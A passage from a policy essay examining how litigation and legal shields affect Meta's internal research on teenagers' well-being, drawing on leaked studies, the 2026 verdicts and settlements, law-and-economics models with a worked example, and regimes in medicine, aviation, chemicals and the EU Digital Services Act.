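The BEEF researcher planned to start sharing the results with other teams in small meetings on October 4, 2021. The day before, Haugen revealed on television that she was the source of the leaked documents. Adam Mosseri later described in court a single team and narrower access, which would make it harder for a researcher to hold such meetings. A product manager who had never heard of a study would be unlikely to ask for it.

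Meta first responded publicly to the leak by saying that outsiders had misunderstood the slides. Its *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) explains that internal slides highlight the worst possible results because the company does this research to find things to improve. That is fair, since researchers looking for problems will not give equal space to what works. But the company also released copies of the leaked presentations with critical notes added, which angered the people who had written them. One complained that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing". Another said the company was trying to discredit the work so thoroughly that it would be as if nothing had leaked. Such treatment might discourage researchers from proposing sensitive studies even if lawyers never reviewed any.

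A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company should not release its user research because the leak had shown that such research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. This concern is about publicity, although people suing Meta could misrepresent research too. It is a reason not to publish research, but not a reason to avoid doing it.

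The 2018 survey of 20,000 Facebook users supports the analyst's point. The researchers estimated that 55 percent had mild "problematic use" and 3.1 percent had severe problematic use. They applied the term to people who felt unable to control their use and whose sleep, relationships or work suffered. *New Smoking Gun Meta Docs, the AI Super PAC Preemption Machine*, a newsletter by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, added the two figures and reported "some level of social media addiction" among 58 percent of users. Most of those users had only mild problems, and the researchers had not diagnosed anyone with an addiction.

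Meta's own version was misleading in the opposite direction. According to Lieff Cabraser, the company published research that gave 3.1 percent as an "upper bound" for problematic use. Readers needed to know that its researchers had put another 55 percent in a milder category, though Meta may have had a good reason to count only severe cases. In 2019 Meta revised its questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and got 12.5 percent. The districts say Meta never published that figure. A former Facebook safety executive told the Tennessee jury that Meta's definition of problematic use was deficient and lacked data (Law360, *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*).

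If Meta had published the 2018 questions and full results, readers could have corrected both the 58 percent and the 3.1 percent figures. Keeping them secret didn't prevent the misreading, and it weakens Meta's defense. The Jerusalem Post reported that the company says its research showed no clear link between teenagers' social media use and a lack of well-being, but outsiders cannot check this against studies they have not seen.

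### MYST and other studies after the leak

Research on teenagers continued under the new arrangements. The districts' brief describes three large studies from 2022 and 2023.

| Study | Question | Design and sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician study, 2022 | What do mental health professionals think social media does to their patients? | Survey and interviews with more than 1,000 clinicians | 85 percent of U.S. clinicians thought social media could be addictive, and 81 percent said it worsened patients' anxiety disorders |
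| MYST, 2023 | Do teenagers notice how they use social media, and can they control it? | Repeated surveys of 4,000 U.S. teenagers over a school year | Early results: 37 percent reported low attentiveness on Instagram, and 28 percent had trouble controlling their use |
| Twelve-country survey, 2023 | Which behavior on the apps goes with a feeling of low control? | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults on Facebook and Instagram | Nearly 40 percent of teenagers reported low attentiveness on Instagram, and 20 percent had trouble controlling their use |

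The districts say Meta never disclosed the results of MYST or the twelve-country survey. They do not say who decided this or why. Many internal company surveys go unpublished, so nondisclosure alone is not evidence of a legal strategy. The studies are also limited as evidence of harm, because the clinicians see people who are already ill and a teenager who scrolls without paying attention may not be harmed by it.

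MYST is the most important study here because lawyers were certainly involved. According to a document the districts quote, the study started "following resolution of a senior leadership-level legal escalation". This suggests that someone raised a legal objection the team could not settle, and that senior leaders then let the study go ahead. Lawyers had discussed changes to the proposal with employees in late 2022, and the design did change, but any of those lawyers who wanted to block the study completely did not succeed.

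The lawyers may still have changed what the study could discover. Judge Williams described them as trying to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The study's full name is "Meta and Youth Social Emotional Trends", but the goals quoted in the brief concern whether teenagers use the apps on purpose and feel able to stop, not whether they become depressed. Perhaps the researchers always wanted to study self-control, or perhaps they dropped questions about mental health after talking to lawyers. Meta has handed over seven versions of the study, which should help show which happened. Comparing the first and last questionnaires would be more informative than any of the published percentages.

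Journalists and lawyers have also made too much of one MYST result. The researchers found no association between parental supervision and teenagers' attentiveness or control. The American Bazaar reported that parents' efforts to control social media use make little difference to compulsive use. (It gives the sample as 1,000 teenagers and their parents. This smaller sample may be an early round, or only the families in which a parent also took part.) The districts conclude that parents and family circumstances are not to blame. But parents may supervise more closely when a child is already struggling, which could hide a real benefit.

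Researchers still worried about leaks. One objected to a "cute acronym" because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

### Why a count of studies settles little

Meta points to almost 180 approved virtual reality studies, while its critics cite a catalogue of 31 internal studies. *Mountains of Evidence* describes that catalogue in After Babel, the newsletter of Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The two counts cover different products, and the studies were selected in different ways, so the totals can't be meaningfully compared.

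Neither side has a public list of the proposals that Meta refused. If Meta approved 180 of 190 proposed studies, its review process was lenient, but if researchers proposed 600, it stopped most of them. Even a high approval rate could mislead, because the 180 could include many studies of rude language and few of adults approaching children. Researchers also learn what reviewers will accept and stop proposing anything else, so a strict process can eventually have almost no refusals.

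There is no baseline from before 2021 either. The timetable in the BEEF deck shows that the survey went through a research review and a separate survey review before the leak, and that it started about two weeks late. Instagram was therefore already reviewing research before the changes that Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage describe. But one survey cannot show how often the earlier reviewers refused a study or removed a question, and BEEF was not a virtual-reality project.

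The studies the public can see are an even less representative group. According to After Babel, all 31 came from whistleblowers or litigation. Whistleblowers copy documents that alarm them, and plaintiffs' lawyers attach exhibits that help their clients, so a study that found no harm is unlikely to reach the catalogue. Meta also affects the selection by claiming privilege and trying to keep exhibits out of the public record. The Tech Oversight Project reported that Meta had asked the court to strike documents quoted in the school districts' case.

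Plaintiffs also have a reason to show that Meta did plenty of research. Tennessee's attorney general told jurors that Meta employees had learned of the dangers through a "systematic research program" but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. To win a failure-to-warn case, a state needs studies that exist. Studies that Meta never started are little help, so they rarely appear in the exhibits. The litigation record therefore reveals much about what Meta knew but little about what it chose not to study.

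### What would be better evidence

Meta has shown that it can give up control over publication. Outside academics worked with its researchers on a set of studies about the 2020 U.S. election, and the company had no authority to restrict their findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). A newer pilot program gives selected researchers Instagram data on the well-being of teenagers and young adults. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) says the nonprofit Center for Open Science runs the program with the company. Researchers register their plans in advance and get early peer review, and Meta does not choose them or comment on their questions.

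These projects make it harder to hide an unwelcome result. They do not replace internal harm research, because Meta still decides which data to share, and outsiders cannot test a change to the product with shared data alone. They also provide no information about what Meta's own researchers proposed.

To learn which studies were run, changed or stopped, an investigator would need a log of every proposal, starting some years before the leak. Each entry should include the original question, the changes reviewers asked for, who made the decision, the final questionnaire and who received the results. Meta could provide most of this without revealing legal advice. To keep either side from choosing the examples, a judge could have an outside expert draw 100 proposals at random and compare the first version of each with the last.

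The log would be most useful for comparisons. If it showed, for example, that Meta approved fewer studies of harm to teenagers after 2021 but just as many studies of photo editing, that would suggest reviewers had become more cautious about harm in particular. If both fell equally, a general cut in research or a slower process would be the better explanation. Interviews with researchers could help identify studies that nobody proposed because they expected a refusal.

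It would still be hard to tell why Meta had become more cautious. The leak came in the fall of 2021 and the federal case began in October 2022, but any lawyer could have seen after the leak that such a case was likely. Comparing Meta with other companies could help separate the two causes. TikTok, Snap and YouTube faced the same wave of lawsuits without a leak on the scale of Haugen's. Lawsuits would be the likelier cause if these companies' studies of harm to teenagers declined at the same time as Meta's, and the leak would be likelier if only Meta's declined.

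## The theory of how liability affects a company's choice to study harm

Theorists have made opposing predictions about companies that expect to be sued. Some predict that these companies will avoid studying their products, because a study creates proof of what they knew. Others predict that they will study them, because a company liable for what it should have known can owe damages even if it did no research. The predictions rest on different assumptions about what victims can prove when the company has no study.

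### Ignorance as protection

Wagner (1997), a law professor, argued for the first prediction in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, which is about chemicals that may cause cancer or birth defects long after exposure. Someone who sues over such harm must show that the product more likely than not caused it, and courts expect scientific research to support the claim. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research because it knows what is in the product (often a trade secret) and roughly who has been exposed. If it runs no tests, the victim usually has no case.

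Some of the missing knowledge is nobody's fault, because researchers can't give people a suspected poison and results from animals may not apply to humans. But many chemicals just haven't been tested, and Wagner objects that courts make victims bear both kinds of uncertainty.

Testing a product doesn't reliably protect a company from liability. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was "state of the art" when it sold the product, but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses the defense and its own results become evidence against it. Wagner concluded that under these rules "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance."

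Wagner's main evidence is that more than 80 percent of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. That fits the argument but does not prove it, since a company might skip tests simply because they cost money and win no customers. Wagner blames markets and regulators as well as the liability rules.

Wagner also limits the argument to delayed harms that have many possible causes, and to cases where the manufacturer expects nobody else to do the research. It therefore fits some social media harms better than others. When a product injures people immediately, they have evidence without the company's help. A teenager who receives a sexual message from a stranger can likewise show it to a jury, so a platform gains little protection from not studying that harm. Depression is closer to the chemical harms Wagner discusses, because it has many causes and outsiders can rarely test whether the platform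 is one of them.

Outside research may also be a weaker check than it seems. Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and also pay to discredit public research that points to harm.

### Ignorance as an expense

The economist Steven Shavell reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), but that conclusion depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

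Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize his results as showing that strict liability leads companies to gather the amount of information that is best for society, and then to take the right amount of care. The intuition is that a company that pays for all the harm also keeps all the savings from preventing it, so it will buy any study that is worth its price to society.

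The effect of a negligence rule is less predictable. A court may ask only whether the company took enough care, or also whether it should have investigated, and Shavell found that the incentive to investigate depends on such details. In related work, he and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can even lead companies to gather too much information, because those that meet the standard of care escape liability.

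Wagner objected that Shavell assumed victims could get information elsewhere and win without the company's research. If they can't, the company does not pay for all the harm, even under strict liability. The two disagree mainly about that assumption, so someone could accept Shavell's reasoning and still expect Wagner's result wherever victims depend on the company for proof.

Insurance also weakens Shavell's prediction. He assumed that companies care only about average cost and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied potential injurers who dislike risk and can insure against it. An injurer who stays uninformed can buy a policy priced for the average danger, while one who investigates may learn that the activity is unusually dangerous and face higher costs. In their model, some injurers do better without the information even though it is free. This probably matters less for Meta,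 whose settlement with the states is far larger than an ordinary liability policy would cover.

### Making companies disclose what they find

To stop companies from hiding bad results, a legislature could require them to publish everything. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain how that could backfire. In their model, each company sells a different product and can pay to learn how dangerous it is. Consumers know the average danger of all products but can't tell whether a silent company has done a study.

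When disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers become suspicious of silence, but their suspicion is limited because some silent companies really don't know how harmful their products are. To use invented numbers, suppose that a product's harm is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and that half of all companies have studied theirs. Consumers who reason correctly will expect about $5.90 of harm from a silent company. A company that discovers $9 of harm therefore says nothing and is treated as a $5.90 risk. Companies that never studied their products are treated the same way, although those products cause an average of $5 of harm.

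Compulsory disclosure prevents a company from hiding unwelcome results, which makes studies less valuable to it. Consumers learn more from each study, but companies do fewer of them. Polinsky and Shavell show that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple test for deciding which is better.

When liability is added to the model, the results stay the same under negligence, because companies take the required care and never have to pay. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because consumers who expect full compensation don't care about the danger. Companies still have a reason to study the danger, since they need to know their future liability costs to set a price.

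The model fits internal harm research only loosely. To keep the mathematics of negligence simple, Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company chooses its level of care before it learns how harmful the product is. A study can then change prices and sales but can't make the product safer, although improving safety is the main reason to want a study at a platform. A study in this model also doesn't help anyone win a lawsuit. The finding that does apply to platforms is that secrecy encourages research but lets companies publish only the flattering results.

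### A worked example

The main argument can be illustrated with a short calculation using invented numbers. A company is about to release a product that has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $100 million of harm. A $1 million study would reveal whether it is dangerous, and a $10 million fix would cut the harm to $25 million.

In this example, victims have a 30 percent chance of winning if there is no study and an 80 percent chance if they can show one to a jury. When they win, the company pays for all the remaining harm. The company wants the lowest expected cost, which here excludes legal fees.

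Without a study, the company expects to pay 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6. A study that opponents can get in discovery costs 1. If the product is dangerous, the company also pays 10 for the fix and expects to pay 80 percent of the remaining 25 in damages, which is 20. The expected total with the study is 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 7.

The company therefore skips the study to save 1, and society loses 12. Without the study, the expected harm is 20. With the study and the fix, the total cost to society, including harm that courts never compensate, is 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 25) = 8.

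Suppose a legal shield keeps the study out of court. Victims' chance of winning returns to 30 percent, and the company's cost falls to 1 + 0.2 × (10 + 7.5) = 4.5, so it does the study and fixes the product. In this case, the business groups' argument for confidentiality is right. Even the victims are better off as a group, because the fix prevents far more harm than the lawsuits lost because of the shield would have compensated.

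Courts could induce the company to do the same study without a shield by enforcing a duty to know. If victims win 80 percent of the time whether or not the company has studied the harm, doing nothing costs it 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16. Fixing the product without studying it costs 14, and studying first costs 7, so the company studies.

The shield gives the company a reason to study harm in this example partly because the fix is cheap. If the fix cost 30, a company whose shielded study showed danger would expect to pay 37.5 if it fixed the product (30 for the fix and 7.5 in damages) and 30 if it did not. The company would leave the product alone whatever the study found, so it would have no reason to pay for the study.

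| Company's choice | Expected cost if the fix costs 10 | Expected cost if the fix costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 6 | 6 |
| Study that opponents can obtain, then fix | 7 | 11 |
| Shielded study, then the cheaper response | 4.5 (fix) | 7 (no fix) |
| No study or fix, with a duty to know | 16 | 16 |

With the expensive fix, the duty to know still leads the company to study and fix the harm, because doing so costs it 11 and doing nothing costs it 16. Society also gains from the study, since the total cost falls from 20 to 12.

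More generally, with these numbers, a shield leads a company to study a product it would otherwise have ignored only if the fix costs between 5 and 17.5. Above 17.5, the company won't do the study even in secret. Below 5, it would act without a shield, either by studying the product first or, if the fix costs less than about 4.4, by fixing it without a study. In that last case, a shield can still lead the company to study first, which saves it from fixing a harmless product. At a platform, most of the cost of a fix may come from people using the product less, rather than from engineering. According to George Volichenko, that is what stopped Instagram's well-being team from turning on Take a Break automatically for younger teenagers, and confidentiality would not have helped.

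The example also shows how close the two predictions are. If victims always won, the company's costs would equal society's, 20 without a study and 8 with one, and it would study, as Shavell predicts. If victims win 30 percent of the time without a study, the company stays ignorant, as Wagner predicts. With the cheap fix, it would study once that chance rose above 35 percent, so courts would not need to enforce a perfect duty to know. With the expensive fix, the chance would have to exceed 55 percent.

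A court could also reward the company for acting on what it learned. If jurors treated the cheap fix as reasonable care, and victims' chance of winning after a fix fell from 80 to 30 percent, the company's cost would be 4.5, the same as with the shield, and the public could see the study. This would not make studying worthwhile if the fix were expensive, because the company's cost would then be 8.5.

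These results depend on the invented numbers, and the example leaves out a lot. Real studies give uncertain answers. A reassuring result can help a company in court, which gives the company a reason to do the study. A company may also face lawsuits over a harmless product, or already have so many damaging documents that one more makes little difference.

### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss, meant to punish and deter. Economists often justify them as a correction for cases in which the injurer escapes liability. If victims win only 30 percent of the time and recover just their losses, the company pays for 30 percent of the harm on average. Awards of about 3.3 times the loss would make it pay for all of the harm. If victims win 80 percent of the time, awards of 1.25 times the loss are enough. On this reasoning, the company that avoided learning about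 the harm should pay the larger multiple, because it is more likely to escape liability.

Courts tend to do the opposite. They reserve punitive damages for conduct such as malice or conscious disregard of a danger, which is easier to prove with an internal report. Suppose jurors double the award whenever a study exists, even if the company has made the cheap fix. Studying then costs the company 11 instead of 7, so it has a much stronger reason not to study.

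A more careful jury would double the award only if the company knew of the danger and did nothing. A company that studies and fixes the product would still pay 7, so the doubling would not further discourage research. If the jury also doubled the award for deliberate ignorance, the cost of not studying would rise to 12, and the company would study. Punitive damages can therefore encourage or discourage research, depending on whether jurors punish knowing of the danger, failing to act on that knowledge or choosing not to investigate.

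### The 2026 verdicts and settlements

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One, in Los Angeles, awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, half of it as compensation and half as punitive damages. Both companies then asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favor, according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by July Meta was appealing (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

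A $6 million award is tiny for companies of this size, but there are thousands of similar suits, and 2,000 such awards would total $12 billion. A single verdict could therefore affect a company's decisions about research, although this total isn't a forecast, because cases can vary widely in strength.

The verdict form in the Los Angeles case asked in a single question whether YouTube knew or should have known of the danger. Ignorance was therefore not a complete defense, as in Shavell's model, but a "yes" does not show which possibility persuaded the jurors. The verdict makes ignorance more expensive if they would have said yes without any internal documents, and research more expensive if the documents decided it.

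In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. Meta said it would appeal. Companies lose deception cases because of a gap between what they say and what is true, so they have more ways to avoid losing. They can avoid finding out, stop reassuring parents, or publish what they know. The state also had evidence from outside Meta's files, because its investigators had set up accounts posing as children. Where outsiders can gather such evidence, Wagner's argument for staying ignorant is weaker.

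Tennessee's case ended in August without a verdict, in a settlement that included new safety rules. In *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media lawsuit*, Hall (2026) calls it a record settlement.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories in the larger settlement that ended the Oakland trial that month (News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026)). It admitted no wrongdoing. The amount does not show how much Meta paid because of its research. The company may have been paying to avoid a finding about its product's design, or to keep more documents from being read aloud in court.

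### What companies may learn from paying

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the Oakland settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". He thinks the lesson is that companies must build in child safety. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes his statement and reports that others are less certain the settlement will lead to meaningful change.

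Steyer may well be right about product design, since the settlement requires Meta to restrict late-night access and limit teenagers' daily time on its apps. But he credits the settlement partly to the "devastating evidence" emerging at the trial, and the evidence there included Meta's internal messages and data. Liability may therefore discourage research, because an executive at another company who accepts his explanation could decide to collect less data of this kind.

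Wagner's work supports that more pessimistic reading, although most of it is about chemicals and all of it predates these verdicts. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner argues for liability rules that require companies to disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning, rather than for courts to go easier on companies that do research. That requirement is the duty to know from the worked example, and to enforce it a court would have to decide which studies a reasonable company would have run. That decision is easier for a standard toxicity test than for a new feature on a social media app.

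The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In the D.C. privilege dispute, they warned that executives would become less candid without confidentiality. That warning concerned legal advice, not research, but the reasoning is similar and matches the shielded case with the cheap fix. They don't address the expensive fix, where a company prefers not to know even with full confidentiality.

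Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, complained to jurors that Meta had not warned the public, which suggests another way for companies to limit their liability. On this view, Meta got into trouble by staying silent about its research, and a company that warned parents promptly would have much less to fear from its own files. A warning usually costs less than redesigning a product, so it could serve as a cheap fix, but it also reveals the danger to everyone who might sue over earlier harm.

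Meta's defense in Tennessee offered a reason to study harm that does not depend on courts. The Instagram executive responsible for its algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. In the worked example, a discoverable study and cheap fix cost the company only 1 more than ignorance, so any business benefit above 1 would make research the better choice. The executive had an obvious interest in saying this to a jury, and the claim is more plausible for some harms than others. Users who receive threats may leave the app, but compulsive scrolling by teenagers is profitable, at least in the short term.

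If companies respond to lawsuits as these models predict, they are likely to keep studying problems that victims can prove without the company's data and that are cheap to fix, such as unwanted messages from strangers. They are most likely to cut studies of compulsive use and depression, where victims most need that data and fixing the problem may reduce the time teenagers spend on the product.

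## What happened where the law shields or compels safety research

Hospitals, airlines, chemical makers and drug companies have worked for decades under laws that either keep some of their safety research out of court or require them to do such research. Since 2023, the European Union has also required the largest platforms to assess the harm they may cause. These laws offer a rough test of the incentive model, which predicts that a shield leads companies to study problems that are cheap to fix, and that an enforced duty leads them to study expensive ones too.

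### A privilege for self-criticism

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate sued a Washington hospital for malpractice and asked for the minutes of meetings where its doctors had reviewed the death. The federal judge refused because he thought doctors would stop criticizing each other's work if a lawyer could later read their comments to a jury, and patients would then get worse care. His ruling started the self-critical analysis privilege, which protects an organization's candid review of its own conduct. A year later, another judge applied the idea to a company's study of its hiring practices.

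Most courts later rejected the privilege or narrowed it. The Supreme Court considered a similar privilege in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), where a university wanted to withhold confidential reviews of professors seeking tenure. The justices accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought others might respond by backing up their criticism with specific examples. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a cruise line withhold records of its routine safety reviews from an injured seaman. The judges reasoned that companies have many other reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding lawsuits.

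The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the judges in the federal multidistrict case, so Meta would be unlikely to succeed in withholding a survey of teenagers under the self-critical analysis privilege. But the courts in *Bredice* and *Dowling* were both predicting how people behave without having measured it.

### Hospitals

Legislators gave hospitals much of the legal protection that judges would not. Nearly every state protects medical peer review, in which doctors evaluate a colleague's care. Congress added a federal shield in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under this law, a hospital sends reports of errors and near misses to an outside patient safety organization, which analyzes them for patterns across hospitals. Opponents in a lawsuit generally cannot obtain this material, but they can still get medical records and other files that the hospital keeps for ordinary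 purposes. A similar law for platforms might protect an analysis of why teenagers see so much bullying, but leave the server logs open to discovery.

Evidence that these shields make staff more candid is weak. The U.S. health department's inspector general, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), studied Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008, when state privileges were widespread but the federal system was not yet fully running. The hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 percent of the harm, mainly because staff did not recognize most of the events as reportable. A privilege cannot fix that failure of recognition. In 2019 the inspector general found that 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80 percent of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm. But the hospitals were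 judging their own success, and those that joined may already have cared more about safety.

The law professor Joanna Schwartz tested the claim that lawsuits stop organizations from learning. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed more than 400 hospital staff who handled risk, claims or patient safety, and interviewed 35 people in depth. More than 95 percent of the hospitals in her study used information from lawsuits in their safety work. Some claims revealed errors that nobody had reported internally, and lawsuit files could show weaknesses in a hospital's procedures.

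Her findings on police departments are more mixed. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), she found that most of the departments she studied did little to collect or analyze information from suits against them. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012) looks at a few that did. Lawsuits alerted these departments to alleged misconduct that civilian complaints and officers' own reports had not revealed, and discovery produced details that internal investigators had missed.

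Schwartz's findings are good evidence that an organization can be sued often and still study its mistakes, but weaker evidence that hospitals could do without a legal shield, because the hospitals she surveyed generally had one. A hospital may also learn from a malpractice claim about an injury it had missed, whereas the public has mostly learned from the suits against Meta what Meta's researchers already knew. A patient can usually prove an injury with her own medical records and an outside expert, while a teenager has no comparable record of what a feed did to her.

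Disclosing errors can also cost less than lawyers fear. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims against the University of Michigan's health system fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits after it began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not account for the whole drop.

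### Confidential reports and environmental audits

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance to land. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA, which cannot punish pilots, run it from 1976. NASA removes names from each report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

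NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year, but it warns that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. Secrecy can also weaken oversight. In *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA for failing to use reports from a related airline program to find national trends.

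Aviation reporting protects individuals who admit mistakes, and pilots have an interest in avoiding crashes. A Meta researcher who finds that a feature harms teenagers is instead describing a product that her employer profits from, so she may need protection from her employer more than from a regulator.

State environmental laws come closer to what a company like Meta might ask for. In 1993 Oregon passed the first environmental-audit privilege, which keeps a company's audit of its own pollution out of court. More than 20 states adopted such a privilege, an immunity from penalties for companies that report and fix violations, or both.

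Companies had good reasons to audit even without the new laws. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, more than 90 percent of companies that did audits said they wanted to find violations before inspectors did. A 1998 comparison of states by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant sign that the laws had increased auditing. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected or penalized them, and if they had immunity. That suggests a promise of leniency works best when a company also expects to be caught. The comparison with platform research is limited, though, because an environmental audit checks a factory against a known legal limit, and no such limit exists for how much worse Instagram may make a teenager feel.

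### Chemicals and medicines

American chemical law shows the danger of requiring companies to report evidence of harm without requiring them to look for it. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information suggesting a substantial risk to health or the environment must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. Many companies didn't, and when the EPA offered in 1991 to cap penalties for overdue reports, they handed over more than 10,000 studies and other documents.

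In a later case, the EPA alleged that DuPont had known since 1981 that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The EPA could not have brought this case if DuPont had never tested its workers' blood, which is Wagner's point about choosing ignorance. The EPA could order tests, but it had done so for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979, according to a 2005 Government Accountability Office report.

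Medicines have a much stronger rule. Since 1962, a company has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before selling it, so it cannot sell a drug it has chosen not to study. The duty weakens once the drug is on the market. A 2003 law requires studies of many drugs in children, but companies can often finish them after approval for adults. *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies* (Hwang et al., 2018) followed 222 such studies and found that companies had completed only about a third.

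Drug trials also have a public register, where researchers state in advance what they will measure, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 57 percent reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Afterward, when researchers had to register that measure, only 8 percent did. Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, because it leaves a new treatment less room to improve outcomes.

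A 2007 law goes further and requires sponsors of many trials to publish their results, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials and found that 41 percent had met the deadline. The FDA had not yet fined anyone for missing it.

A platform could register its studies in the same way. If Meta had publicly registered the first questionnaire for MYST, anyone could see which questions were later dropped. But platforms have no equivalent to the strongest part of drug law, because no regulator has to approve a new feed before teenagers use it.

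### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to minors and to physical and mental well-being. They must take effective steps against these risks, pay for an independent audit and publish a report. They must also keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request.

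The best evidence about the results comes from *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares the published assessments of Meta and TikTok with internal documents from American lawsuits. Meta's assessments present parental supervision as a safety measure but do not give the number of families who use it. According to an expert report in the American litigation, 0.38 percent of young U.S. Instagram users were enrolled in March 2025. TikTok's leaders initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5 percent. According to a Meta document, bullying, self-harm and violent content were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. Numbers like these are largely missing from the European reports.

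The companies had measured their safety tools but did not publish the measurements, even under a law requiring them to assess risk. The comparison is limited because plaintiffs' lawyers chose many of the American documents, and because the DSA lets companies leave confidential information out of the public version, so the Commission may have seen more. Still, others have reached similar conclusions. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), written by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, concludes that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency as they stand. A companion report on Snap and YouTube in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* series says the companies have the technical ability but lack motivation and transparency.

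The Commission has also criticized some assessments. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law and faulted the company's risk assessment. By November the EU was telling TikTok to change its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). On December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar finding about scam advertisements. The Commission thinks that Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe the scams were, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. Meta can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The finding concerns fraud rather than children, but the same duty to assess risk applies.

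The DSA also lets outside researchers check on platforms by requesting publicly accessible data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks, although they cannot make Meta run an experiment it abandoned. Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* (McNeil, 2025) reported that the fines could run to billions of dollars. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers. In another case, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify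 reporting illegal content*).

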